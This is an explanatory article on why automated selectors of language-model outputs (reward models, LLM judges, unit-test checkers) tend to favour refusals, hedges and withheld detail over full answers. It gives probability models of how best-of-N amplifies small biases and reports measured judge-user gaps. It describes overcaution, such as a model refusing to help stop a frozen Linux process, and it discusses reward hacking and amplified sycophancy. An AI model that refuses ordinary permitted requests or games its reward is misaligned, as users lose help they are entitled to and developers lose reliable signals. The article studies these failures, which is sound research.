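# Why automated selection of AI outputs tends toward caution

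## How automated selectors work and what counts as a cautious output

Large language models write by sampling, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Developers draw several answers and use a second program to pick one, or to rank them so that they can train the model on the best. A selector is any automated system that scores, ranks or compares candidate outputs so that the developer can keep one. The model that writes the candidates is the generator. Human raters still do some of the selecting, but they are slow and expensive.

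Users may disagree with a selector's choice, and one recurring disagreement is about caution. Selectors sometimes favour a response that refuses, withholds detail, hedges or changes little when users would have preferred the other one.

### Four kinds of caution

A false refusal is a model's refusal of a harmless request. In 2023, people trying out new chat models often asked how to kill a Linux process, which means to stop a program. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers train language models, reprints one reply in which the model declined to help anyone "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being". *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for false refusals with 250 safe prompts, many of which merely sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

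Suppose a generator produces four candidates for the prompt "How do I kill a Linux process that has frozen?"

- A gives the commands: find the process number with `pgrep`, run `kill` with that number, and if the program is still there after a few seconds, run `kill -9`.
- B gives the same commands and wraps them in warnings: you may lose unsaved work, the system may become unstable, ask an administrator if in doubt.
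- C explains that Linux has tools for listing processes and for ending them, and names none.
- D replies that it cannot help with killing or harming processes.

A answers in full, B hedges, C withholds detail and D refuses. An output can also be cautious by changing little, but only when there is an existing text to edit. For example, if the same user pastes in a script that should stop the frozen program but doesn't, and asks for a fix, a reply that only corrects one misspelt comment has changed little.

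Researchers classify these behaviours differently. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes five strategies ranging from direct refusal to full compliance. Three of them count as refusals here: refusing outright, refusing with reasons, and refusing while redirecting to a safer topic. The paper's "partial compliance" is candidate C, a response that looks cooperative but stays vague, without disclosing that anything has been withheld.

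The stated reason for a refusal also matters. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, separates ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or morality, from technical refusals, which cite a limit of the system, such as no live data. Pasch also distinguishes refusals from disclaimers, where the model states a reservation and then answers at least part of the question. Candidate D is an ethical refusal, and B comes close to a disclaimer.

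*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) codes a response by what it delivers, because that can differ from what the model announces. The real Linux reply, for example, opened with a moral objection but went on to recommend several tools for managing processes. Someone who read only the first sentence would classify it as an ethical refusal, yet the reply included the right command, `kill`, without explaining how to use it. None of these three schemes has a category for outputs that change little, because all of them measure how much of a request the model fulfilled.

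### Where selectors sit

The simplest time to use a selector is when the system answers a prompt. In best-of-N, the system draws N candidates for one prompt, scores each, and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. A program that reorders candidates this way is called a reranker, and it leaves the generator unchanged. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computing power on each query, often rely on related techniques.

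Rejection sampling begins the same way, but the developer then trains on the results. The developer draws a batch of answers to each prompt (10 to 30 or more is common), scores them all, and fine-tunes the generator on the winners. Keeping the best answer to every prompt yields one training example per prompt, however poor the answers were, while keeping the highest-scoring answers across the whole set yields several examples for some prompts and none for others. Under the second rule, a selector that gave low scores to every answer on a sensitive-sounding topic could remove that topic from the training data entirely.

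In reinforcement learning, the selector supplies the reward. The generator answers a prompt, the selector scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats over thousands or even millions of batches. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the generator strays far from its starting point. Without the penalty, the generator tends to find answers that score well but that people don't like.

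Finally, selectors are used in benchmarks, where they compare answers from different models and the tally becomes a leaderboard score. Users don't receive the winning answers, but if a developer releases whichever version scores higher, the selector's choices still determine which model users get.

These positions differ in how long a mistake lasts. In best-of-N, a mistaken preference for candidate B over candidate A wastes a little of one user's time. In rejection sampling and reinforcement learning, the same preference can become part of the generator, and the next round of selection starts from that changed generator. Drift is the shift toward cautious outputs that builds up over these rounds.

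### How a reward model learns to score

A reward model is a language model modified to return a score instead of text. Developers add a small layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of a response into that score. Annotators then read pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one in each pair, and training adjusts the model until the chosen response tends to score higher than the rejected one.

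The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Suppose that midway through training the full answer A has a score of 1.0 and the hedged answer B has 1.5. The difference is -0.5, so the predicted probability that annotators will choose A over B is 1/(1 + exp(0.5)), or about 0.38. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotators' actual choice. It is 0.97 if they chose A and 0.47 if they chose B. Training raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, and the change is larger when the model had given that choice a low probability.

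The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten to every score would change nothing, so a score of 1.5 has no meaning by itself and doesn't mark an answer as good. The score also doesn't show whether it came from the warnings in B or from something else about the wording. Best-of-N ignores the size of the difference. Under the formula, B would be chosen over A 62 times in 100, but a system that keeps the top score will choose B over A every time, and a larger N can make such a slight preference even stronger.

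*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) applies the same logic to reward models. Its benchmark, RewardBench, pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt and counts how often the reward model scores the better one higher. The safety part uses 154 prompts from XSTest that a model should refuse and 250 that it should answer. A reward model that scored every refusal highly would do well on the first group and badly on the second, so separate scores for the two groups are more informative than a single safety score.

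A process reward model is trained on labels that mark individual steps of reasoning as right or wrong. It scores each step, while an ordinary reward model scores only the whole answer.

### How a judge compares two answers

A judge is a language model instructed to rate or compare responses. It may need no special training. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote a prompt that others still copy. The prompt contains the user's question, two answers labeled A and B, and a page of instructions. The judge must weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. It writes a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or a tie, and a script extracts the verdict.

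Those instructions don't mention safety or refusing. "Depth" and "level of detail" should, if anything, favour the full answer to the Linux question over the vague one. So if a judge with this prompt picks the refusal, the reason must be mostly what the model learned earlier, including what it learned to treat as helpful.

The order of the answers can affect an automated judge's verdict even when the prompt tells it to ignore order. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped them, its verdict stayed the same in 65% of cases, and the two other judges they tried were less consistent. To correct for this, they suggest running each comparison in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts conflict. With such precautions, GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

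That figure is reassuring about judges in general but gives little evidence about how they treat cautious responses. Refusals made up less than 6% of the responses that Pasch classified, so a judge could disagree with users about most refusals and its overall agreement would be only slightly lower.

Developers can put more into the judge's prompt. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small judges that were given a reference answer, worked examples or a rubric (a written list of criteria). The safety rubrics define a correct refusal and penalise hedging and the refusal of safe requests. With a rubric, the largest judge's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench rose from 84% to 95%, while the smallest judge got slightly worse. The gain probably overstates how much rubrics would help in practice, because the researchers wrote a separate rubric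 for each subset of the benchmark. A selector in use would first have to work out whether a request was dangerous or harmless, such as a question about a frozen program.

Because human preference data are expensive, developers often have a judge label pairs of answers and then train a reward model on the labels. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the judge compares two answers using written principles, such as whether an answer encourages violence. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are less noisy but more systematically biased. Noise tends to average out over many pairs, but a judge's bias toward warnings would not, and the reward model would learn it as if it were a human preference.

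### Measuring the selector-user gap

The selector-user gap is how much more often a selector prefers the cautious response than users do, measured on the same candidates. If users pick refusal D over full answer A in 5 of 100 comparisons and a judge picks D in 20 of the same 100, the gap is 15 percentage points. The gap can also be negative. For example, *Diverging Preferences*, a 2024 paper on disagreement among annotators, found that where annotators had split between a reply that complied and one that refused, judges tended to favour the one that complied.

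Pasch measured the gap on 49,938 one-turn comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. A classifier sorted the responses into refusals, disclaimers and ordinary answers. Two model judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, then compared the same pairs that the visitors had voted on, so a difference in verdicts cannot come from one side being given more refusals. Pasch also adjusted for length, because refusals are short and judges often favour longer text.

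Win rates can mislead when selectors differ in how often they declare ties. Visitors declared a tie in 31% of the cases involving ordinary answers, GPT-4o in 9% and Llama 3 in 3%. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) found that a newer judge, GPT-4.1, also rarely declared ties, doing so on only 4.25% of one-turn questions. Fewer ties mean more wins for every kind of answer. In Pasch's data, ordinary answers won 36% of the time with visitors and 46% with GPT-4o, while their ratio of wins to losses hardly changed. A higher win rate for refusals is therefore weak evidence on its own, and should be read alongside their losses or compared with the change for ordinary answers.

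A high refusal rate is even weaker evidence. If the generator writes four refusals, best-of-4 returns a refusal no matter how the selector ranks them. The caution may also come from the developer's instructions at the start of every conversation, or from a separate safety filter that blocks the request before it reaches the generator. Lambert gives much the same reason for not blaming training alone for the famous Linux refusals. A study of caution needs to compare the selector's picks with random picks from the same candidates. Lambert's exercises for students use the same kind of control, pairing each reward-selected training run with a random one.

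Even a well-measured gap between a selector's choices and users' preferences doesn't show which is right, or whether the selector should change. Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 participants to play users with harmless or malicious motives, and the participants preferred full compliance in both roles. A selector that matched their preferences perfectly would therefore help malicious users too. Lambert points out that preference data can also reward flattery, when annotators give more weight to a supportive answer than to an accurate one. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) treats agreement with human labels as a noisy target for this sort of reason, and Pasch declines to say whether the visitors or the judges had the better view of refusals.

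### What could cause the gap

One proposed explanation is that selectors detect errors in what a response says more readily than they detect omissions, so a response that says less gives them less to mark down. Another is that the generator and the judge went through similar safety training, so the judge rewards refusals that it would have written itself. A third is that the metric may give credit for unchanged text or for the absence of mistakes, which rewards a system for doing less.

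Developers may also want the caution. Lambert argues that the balance between safety and other abilities reflects both the training method and the guidelines the development team wrote for its training data. A selector that prefers refusals to dangerous requests more strongly than users do may be working as its developers intended. That explanation is hard to apply to a refusal to help with a frozen Linux program, so the gap between selector and user preferences needs to be measured separately for harmless and harmful prompts.

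## Theory: how choosing the best of many candidates enlarges a small bias

Suppose a selector slightly overrates cautious responses. In best-of-N, it applies that error to every cautious candidate and then keeps only the highest-scoring one, so cautious responses can make up a larger share of what users see than of the candidates. The size of the increase follows from basic probability, given some assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

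### From one in ten to one in two

Suppose 10% of a generator's candidates are cautious, the rest are bold, and users like both kinds equally well. A fair selector would return a cautious answer 10% of the time. Now suppose the selector's scores for each kind are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 0 for bold answers and 1 for cautious ones. If it compared one cautious answer with one bold one, the cautious answer would win 76% of the time instead of 50%.

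In best-of-N, a candidate with score x wins if all N - 1 others score lower. The probability that a randomly drawn candidate scores below x is

F(x) = 0.9 Φ(x) + 0.1 Φ(x - 1)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A cautious candidate with score x therefore wins with probability F(x)^(N-1). The pool contains 0.1N cautious candidates on average, so

share of cautious winners = 0.1N × average of F(x)^(N-1) over cautious candidates' scores.

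Numerical integration gives 20% for N=4 candidates, 34% for N=16 and 48% for N=64, with the same generator and the same selector error in each case.

Cautious answers are more common among high-scoring candidates than among ordinary ones. About 15% of candidates that score around 1 are cautious, compared with about 58% of those that score around 3. A larger pool usually has a higher winning score, so its winner is more likely to be cautious.

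A shift of one standard deviation is a fairly large error. If the shift is only a quarter as big, the cautious answer wins 57% of one-to-one comparisons, and cautious answers make up 16% of the winners at N=64. That is still more than the original 10%, but nobody would notice the difference from a handful of conversations.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this result. Their subject is flattery and agreement with users' false beliefs, but the formula holds for any trait that a response can have. For each candidate, let g be 1 if it has the trait and 0 if not, and let U be the fraction of the generator's answers that score no higher. Then

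share after selection - share before = N × Cov(g, U^(N-1)).

The covariance is positive when answers with the trait tend to have high values of U^(N-1). As N grows, this power concentrates selection on the highest scores. At N=4, a candidate at the 90th percentile of scores is 2.9 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random pick. At N=64, it is only 0.08 times as likely, while a candidate at the 99th percentile is 34 times as likely. With a large N, the chance that a cautious answer is chosen depends on how many of them score at the very top, and hardly at all on their average score.

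### The tails decide what happens at large N

The figures above assume a normal distribution, which nobody has shown to fit real selectors. A Gumbel distribution has a longer upper tail. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, use it to model the random part of annotators' choices because an option's chance of being chosen is then simply proportional to exp(score).

The same rule applies if a selector's scores follow a Gumbel distribution around their averages. A standard Gumbel variable has a standard deviation of 1.28, so a cautious answer that scores one standard deviation too high is exp(1.28), or about 3.6, times as likely to be chosen as a bold one. If there are 10 cautious answers for every 90 bold ones, the share of wins that go to cautious answers rises toward a limit of 36/(36 + 90), or 29%, as N grows. The share is lower in smaller pools, partly because some contain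 no cautious answer at all, which happens 66% of the time at N=4.

Refusals often follow stock wording, so a selector may give them all similar scores, while full answers range from terrible to excellent. The last column of the table keeps the normal distribution and the average advantage of 1, but the scores of cautious answers have half the spread of those of bold ones.

| Candidates (N) | Normal scores | Gumbel scores | Normal scores, cautious answers half as spread out |
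|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| 16 | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| 64 | 48% | 28% | 11% |
| 256 | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| no limit | 100% | 29% | 0% |

In the last column, the strong bias toward caution seen in a small pool disappears in a large one, because with enough candidates some bold answer will score higher than any refusal. Shapira and colleagues make a similar point about training, where rare answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the shift as optimisation gets stronger.

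All three columns are almost the same at N=4, so a developer who tested a selector with four candidates would learn very little about how it behaves with 64. Dorner et al. (2026) proved a related result for accuracy in *ROC-N-Reroll*, showing that, in general, performance with large amounts of computation can't be predicted from results with small amounts. The only safe way to know the share at N=64 is to measure it there.

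### When every candidate refuses

The calculation so far treats each candidate as an independent draw with a 10% chance of being cautious. If the generator refuses each prompt 10% of the time and scores are normally distributed, selection at N=64 would raise the refusal rate to 48%. But the generator could also average 10% by always refusing one prompt in ten and never refusing the rest. The rate would then stay at 10% for any N and any selector, because the candidates for a given prompt would be either all refusals or all non-refusals.

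Real generators are somewhere in between. To collect examples of harmless requests that a model had answered properly, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, took harmless prompts written to look like attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules and drew four answers to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A classifier marked 17.5% of single answers as refusals. If refusals were independent, the chance of four in a row would be 0.175^4, or about 0.1%, and 99.9% of prompts would have at least one answer that wasn't a refusal, but only 91% did.

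The model refused about 9% of the prompts all four times, roughly a hundred times as many as expected if refusals were independent. Those prompts account for about half of all refusals. The other refusals, about 8.5% of all answers, must have come from prompts that the model refused one, two or three times. Between 11% and 34% of prompts therefore had a mixed set of candidates, compared with 54% if refusals had been independent.

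A selector could make a difference only on the mixed prompts, where some candidates were refusals and others were not. A selector that avoided refusals whenever possible would still return one for 9% of prompts, and one that always preferred refusals would return them for at most 43%. Best-of-N therefore does little to fix false refusals that the generator has firmly learned, and it can add only a limited number of new ones.

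Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found even stronger clustering on harmful prompts. Larsen ran 876 of them 20 times each through Llama 3.1 8B, using different random seeds and four settings of temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For 68% of the prompts, all 20 answers got the same label. Since 83% of all answers were refusals, independent draws would have produced 20 matching labels for only 2% or 3% of prompts.

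Requests for copyrighted text made up a large part of the unstable prompts, and 89% of those requests got the same label in fewer than 16 of the 20 runs. Every request about self-harm got the same label in at least 16 runs. Larsen suggests that answers vary when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. If so, a selector has the most influence on borderline requests, where people are also most likely to disagree about whether a refusal was right.

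Temperature matters too. When a second judge labelled Llama's answers, 5% of prompts changed label between seeds at temperature 0, compared with 24% at temperature 1. Developers who use best-of-N normally want varied candidates, and the settings that produce them also give the selector more chances to choose between a refusal and an answer.

Shapira and colleagues' analysis of reinforcement learning contains the same limit. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the change in how often a trait appears is proportional to p(1 - p), where p is the share of the generator's answers to that prompt with the trait. This factor is largest when half the answers have the trait and zero when all or none do. At least in this idealised version, training with a reward model that scores refusals higher therefore can't make the generator refuse a prompt that it never refused before.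 In practice, a change learned on one prompt can spread to others, but the formula treats each prompt separately.

### Why engineers build strict checkers

Some selectors only accept or reject an answer. A common example is unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check the outputs. These selectors can accept a bad answer or reject a good one. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that these two errors have different consequences in best-of-N.

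Let p be the share of good answers among the candidates, a the rate at which the checker accepts bad ones, and b the rate at which it rejects good ones. The system returns one of the accepted answers. If the checker never rejects a good answer, then out of all candidates a share p is good and accepted, and a share (1 - p)a is bad and accepted. With a very large N, the probability that the returned answer is good approaches

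p/(p + (1 - p)a).

If half the candidates are good and the checker accepts one bad answer in five, the limit is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. On a hard problem where only 10% of candidates are good, the same checker's limit is 36%. Drawing more candidates doesn't help, because it adds good and bad accepted answers in the same proportion.

Now let the checker make only the other error. Every answer it accepts is good, so the system fails only when the pool contains nothing that the checker accepts. The probability of finding an accepted answer is

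1 - (1 - p(1 - b))^N

which approaches 1 as N grows. If 20% of candidates are good and the checker recognises all of them, eight draws are enough to find one 83% of the time. If it rejects half of the good ones, sixteen draws succeed 81% of the time. The cost of wrongly rejecting good answers is then extra computing.

The theorem treats the errors one at a time. When a checker makes both, the equations in the paper's appendix give a limit of

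p(1 - b)/(p(1 - b) + (1 - p)a)

so wrong rejections reduce accuracy as well. In the example with half the candidates good and a = 0.2, rejecting 40% of the good answers would lower the limit from 83% to 75%. It isn't quite true, then, that wrong rejections only slow the search, unless the checker accepts no bad answers.

Still, the theorem gives engineers a good reason to be strict. Most checkers have a threshold, and raising it reduces wrong acceptances but increases wrong rejections. If half the candidates are good, a lenient checker that accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 5% of good ones has a limit of 83%. A strict one that accepts 2% of bad answers and rejects 40% of good ones has a limit of 97%. The strict checker makes eight times as many wrong rejections, but it is still the better choice for anyone who can draw more samples. Agrawal and colleagues' own training method makes this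 kind of trade, accepting fewer wrong reasoning steps but rejecting more correct ones.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied programs that passed a benchmark's ordinary unit tests but failed a more thorough set. They drew 200 answers per problem and counted each correct program as a gain and each wrongly accepted one as a loss, since a hidden bug can do more harm than a correct program does good. With realistic penalties for wrongly accepted programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computing was free, and could be zero for a weak model.

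Weaker models also produced more programs that passed the ordinary tests but were wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicated this pattern on three sets of programming problems. So the developers who rely most on repeated sampling, to make a weak model competitive, also have the most reason to want a strict checker. Stroebl and colleagues considered wrong rejections "less of a problem" because one can generate more samples. They added that a checker might reject every correct solution to a problem, but weren't sure whether this happens in practice.

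### Good answers that are not interchangeable

All of this work treats good answers as equally good. That's reasonable for a mathematics problem with one correct result. But if a user asks how to stop a frozen Linux program, a set of commands with no warnings and the same commands surrounded by warnings may both be good, and the user might much prefer one of them. The theorem can't account for that preference. The following example extends the theorem and isn't taken from the paper.

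Suppose every candidate is good, half are bold and half are cautious, and a strict checker rejects 40% of the bold answers and 5% of the cautious ones. Bold answers make more claims, so the checker has more chances to find a mistake or wrongly flag one. Out of 100 bold and 100 cautious answers, it accepts 60 bold and 95 cautious, so the share of bold answers falls from 50% to 39% (60/155).

No value of N fixes this. At N=1, users get the only candidate, which is bold half the time. As N grows, the pool almost always contains a candidate the checker accepts, and the share of bold answers falls toward 39%. Accuracy is 100% throughout. By the theorem's standard, this checker's wrong rejections do no lasting harm, but they change the kind of answer people receive.

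This result requires the checker to reject some good answers, and to reject a larger share of one kind than of the other. If it rejected 40% of both kinds, the mix would stay even and the developer would only have to sample more answers. A developer can't tell which situation they are in from the overall rate of wrong rejection, 22.5% here. They would need separate rates for bold and cautious answers.

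The effect also compounds if the developer trains a new generator on the accepted answers. Each round multiplies the ratio of bold to cautious answers by 0.60/0.95, or 0.63. If each new generator reproduces the mix it was trained on and the checker's rates stay the same, the bold share falls from 50% to 39%, then 28%, then 20% after three rounds. Real training is more complicated than this simple model of drift, and developers can slow the drift by mixing in other data or rebalancing the accepted answers.

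A strict checker could also penalise cautious answers, though. Thorough unit tests for a bug fix, for example, will always reject a patch that changes only one comment. Whether strictness favours caution depends on what the checker looks for, and in particular on whether it counts omissions as errors.

### Selection that is cautious by design

Researchers have also built deliberately careful selectors to stop best-of-N from choosing answers whose scores are wrong, a problem known as reward hacking. As N increases, the top-scoring answer is more likely to be an unusual one that the reward model has overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking by a threshold of selection strength, past which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

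Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that ordinary best-of-N has this defect when N is large. They propose a method based on pessimism, which means giving uncertain scores less weight. Their method limits how far selection can move from the generator's distribution of answers, and they proved that its performance doesn't get worse as N increases. This limit should also restrain the growth of a cautious share from 10% toward 48%, because it restrains all large departures from the generator, including improvements. It can't reduce caution that the generator already has.

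Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that approach too conservative, since it can block unusual answers that really are better. They lower the score of each answer separately:

adjusted score = reward model's score - λ × uncertainty.

The uncertainty estimate comes from a small network trained on typical answers from the generator to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer. Its predictions are worse for answers unlike those it was trained on, so its prediction error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty.

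On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy when choosing by the reward model alone peaked at 79% and fell to 72% with 512 candidates. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 83% and was still 81% with 512. The network had learned only from GSM8K, so a harder set of mostly non-mathematical tasks tested whether the method carries over to other problems. On that set, the reward model's accuracy fell from 17% to 2%, and ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer did best, at 22%.

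The penalty could favour refusing or hedging, though it has no direct connection with either. Suppose full answer A to the Linux question scores 1.5 with an uncertainty of 0.8, because it contains an uncommon command, while refusal D scores 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1. With λ = 1, the adjusted scores are 0.7 and 0.9, and the refusal wins. But if the generator almost never refuses such questions, D is the unfamiliar answer and the penalty counts against it. Yu and colleagues expect their method to work for safety tasks too, but their experiments cover only problems with a correct answer, so they don't show whether the penalty would favour refusals or count against them.

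Another pessimistic method uses several reward models and takes the lowest score. Suppose three models give answer A scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.4, and refusal D scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A has the higher average, 1.4 against 0.8, but D has the higher minimum, so this method selects D. Taking the minimum protects against an answer that one model overrates, as long as the others don't overrate it too. But if all three were trained on data from annotators who liked warnings, they will all overrate warnings, and the minimum won't reveal the error. Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which concluded that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

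Rho and Lee's method lets the selector reject every candidate. Bradley-Terry scores can't support this because they only rank answers. Rho and Lee therefore let annotators reject both answers in each comparison. The model then learns to score an answer above zero when annotators would, on average, rather have it than nothing.

A fixed threshold at zero isn't safe for large pools, because with enough candidates one of them will exceed it by luck. The method therefore raises the threshold with N. Let F(0) be the share of answers to hard prompts that score below zero. The threshold t for N candidates satisfies

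F(t)^N = F(0)

which keeps the chance that a whole pool of such answers falls below the threshold the same as for a single draw. If 95% of answers to hard prompts score below zero, then with 16 candidates an answer has to be in about the top 0.3% to pass.

In Rho and Lee's experiment, a small model continued 1,000 film reviews and a sentiment classifier determined whether the results were positive enough. Ordinary best-of-N wrongly accepted 104 continuations at N=1 and 210 at N=32. With two batches of 16 and the adjusted threshold, wrong acceptances fell to 63, and average quality dropped only slightly. The annotators were simulated and the task was simple, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a chat assistant.

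What the system does after the selector rejects every candidate matters as much as the threshold. Rho and Lee give the example of a customer-service system whose best candidate follows company policy but doesn't help. Rejecting that reply and passing the customer to a human would reduce the number of unhelpful cautious answers. But if the system only says that it can't answer, the customer gets one more refusal, and a threshold that is too high produces many of them. A study of only the accepted answers would miss these refusals.

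### The direction of the bias

Each calculation in this section takes the selector's error as given. If cautious answers score one standard deviation too low instead of too high, the same formula gives a fall in their share from 10% to about 1% at N=16. Shapira and colleagues say much the same about flattery, that optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but doesn't create it. Finding out whether real selectors overrate caution, and by how much, requires comparing their choices with those of users on the same responses.

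## Judges and reward models compared with users on the same responses

Pasch's comparison of two model judges with Chatbot Arena visitors is the most direct measurement of the gap between automated selectors and users. Both judges penalized ethical refusals much less than the visitors did, though the size of the difference depends on how one counts ties. Neither judge favored refusals over ordinary answers.

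### How Pasch sorted the responses

Pasch sorted the nearly 100,000 responses with a classifier built for *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), a companion study of the visitors' votes alone. To build it, Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" and found about 6,700 pairs of responses. Pasch labelled both responses in 1,750 of these pairs by hand and trained a small language model on most of the labels. On responses kept back for testing, the classifier chose the right category out of five 88% of the time.

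The categories are ordinary answers, ethical refusals, technical refusals, ethical disclaimers and technical disclaimers. When a response gave both ethical and technical reasons, Pasch counted it as ethical. A response that declined the request but offered a legal alternative counted as a refusal. A response with a statement about not encouraging gambling, followed by the betting formula, counted as an ethical disclaimer.

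In the full data, the classifier found 2,655 ethical refusals and 3,202 technical ones. Ordinary answers outnumber ethical refusals by 33 to 1, so mislabelling even a small share of them as ethical refusals would noticeably dilute that group. But visitors and judges voted on the same responses, and the labels were the same for both. Labelling mistakes could therefore make the gap between visitors and judges look smaller than it is, but it is hard to see how they could create it.

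### The judges were lenient only toward ethical refusals

Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons when users judged them, 31% when GPT-4o did and 27% when Llama 3 70B did. Pasch calls this moderation bias, a systematic tendency of model evaluators to reward refusals more than users do.

Raw win rates mix the effect of refusing with the effects of other differences between responses. Pasch therefore ran regressions that adjust for each response's length and similarity to the prompt, and for the category of the opposing response. The table gives the change in win rate, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary answer.

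| Type of response | Visitors | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | -32 | -12 | -23 |
| Technical refusal | -20 | -20 | -29 |
| Ethical disclaimer | -6 | -5 | -11 |
| Technical disclaimer | -9 | -6 | -12 |

Technical refusals are a useful control because, like ethical refusals, they are short, often apologetic, and leave the user without an answer. GPT-4o penalised them about as heavily as the visitors did, and Llama 3 penalised them more, so a general tolerance for such replies does not explain the judges' greater leniency toward ethical refusals. The visitors disliked ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both judges penalised technical refusals more.

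The leniency therefore has something to do with ethics, but it may be a result of the other response in the pair. Ethical refusals tend to follow risky or off-colour requests, while technical refusals follow questions such as the current price of gold. If the other answer to a risky request was offensive, a judge might have marked it down, which would raise the refusal's win rate even if the judge didn't rate the refusal itself any higher. Pasch used the standard comparison prompt, which doesn't mention safety, so the judges' instructions don't show which explanation is right.

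Disclaimers show no comparable effect. GPT-4o judged them slightly more favorably than the visitors did, and Llama 3 judged them less favorably. In this data, a judge's leniency toward caution didn't extend to answers that stated a reservation but still helped.

### How ties change the size of the gap

Visitors declared a tie in 41% of the comparisons involving an ethical refusal, GPT-4o in 19% and Llama 3 in 15%. Part of the jump from 8% to 31% therefore comes from the judges declaring ties less often and is unrelated to refusals. The next table shows Pasch's figures recalculated in two other ways.

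| | Visitors | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals: wins in all comparisons | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusals: ties removed | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Ethical refusals: a tie counts as half a win | 29% | 41% | 35% |
| Technical refusals: wins in all comparisons | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Technical refusals: ties removed | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Technical refusals: a tie counts as half a win | 35% | 34% | 29% |

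In the first row, GPT-4o appears nearly four times as favourable to ethical refusals as the visitors were. Removing ties lowers the ratio to just under three for GPT-4o and a little over two for Llama 3, but hardly changes the difference in percentage points.

Removing ties is a problem when both models refused. Visitors often call two refusals a tie, but a judge that picks one of them adds a win for refusals without having preferred a refusal to an answer. Counting a tie as half a win solves this, because two ethical refusals then share one point however the judge votes. It also suits best-of-N, where a system that couldn't separate two candidates would have to pick one at random. With this method, the gap is 12 points for GPT-4o and 6 for Llama 3.

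Those two figures are probably too low, because pairs of refusals always average 50% for both visitors and judges, which pulls their scores together. The regressions adjust for the opposing response and cover losses as well as wins, so ties can be counted the same way there. In the regressions, an ethical refusal lowers a response's score by about 30 points with visitors, 9 with GPT-4o and 20 with Llama 3. The gaps between visitors and the two judges are therefore 21 and 10 points, which are probably the best single estimates from this data. For technical refusals, the gap is about -1 point with GPT-4o and -10 with Llama 3.

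The cleanest measure would use only pairs in which one model refused and the other answered normally. Pasch found that, with users, ethical refusals won 4% of those pairs and technical refusals won 13%. The study of the judges has no matching figure.

However one counts, both judges still ranked refusals below ordinary answers. With GPT-4o, the more lenient of the two, ethical refusals lost 50% of the time and won 31%. Best-of-N selection with a judge like this would on average reduce the number of refusals that reach users, though by less than if users chose for themselves. The judge could still prefer refusals on particular kinds of request, and for those the share of refusals would grow with N.

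### Which refusals users mind most

Visitors objected to some ethical refusals more than others. Pasch ran the prompts that drew these refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags text about violence, hate, illegal activity and similar subjects. The tool flagged only 30% of them, and the rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of comparisons and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. Visitors were somewhat more forgiving when there was an obvious reason to refuse, but even then refusals lost about four times as often as they won.

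Requests about illegal activity were the largest flagged group, and refusals did comparatively well on them, winning 15% and losing 34%. Refusals did no better on violent or sexual prompts than on unflagged prompts. The paper reports that they won 5% and lost 57% on both the 234 violent prompts and the 42 sexual ones, but the identical rates may be a copying error. Pasch notes that people's views of such content depend on culture and on the platform.

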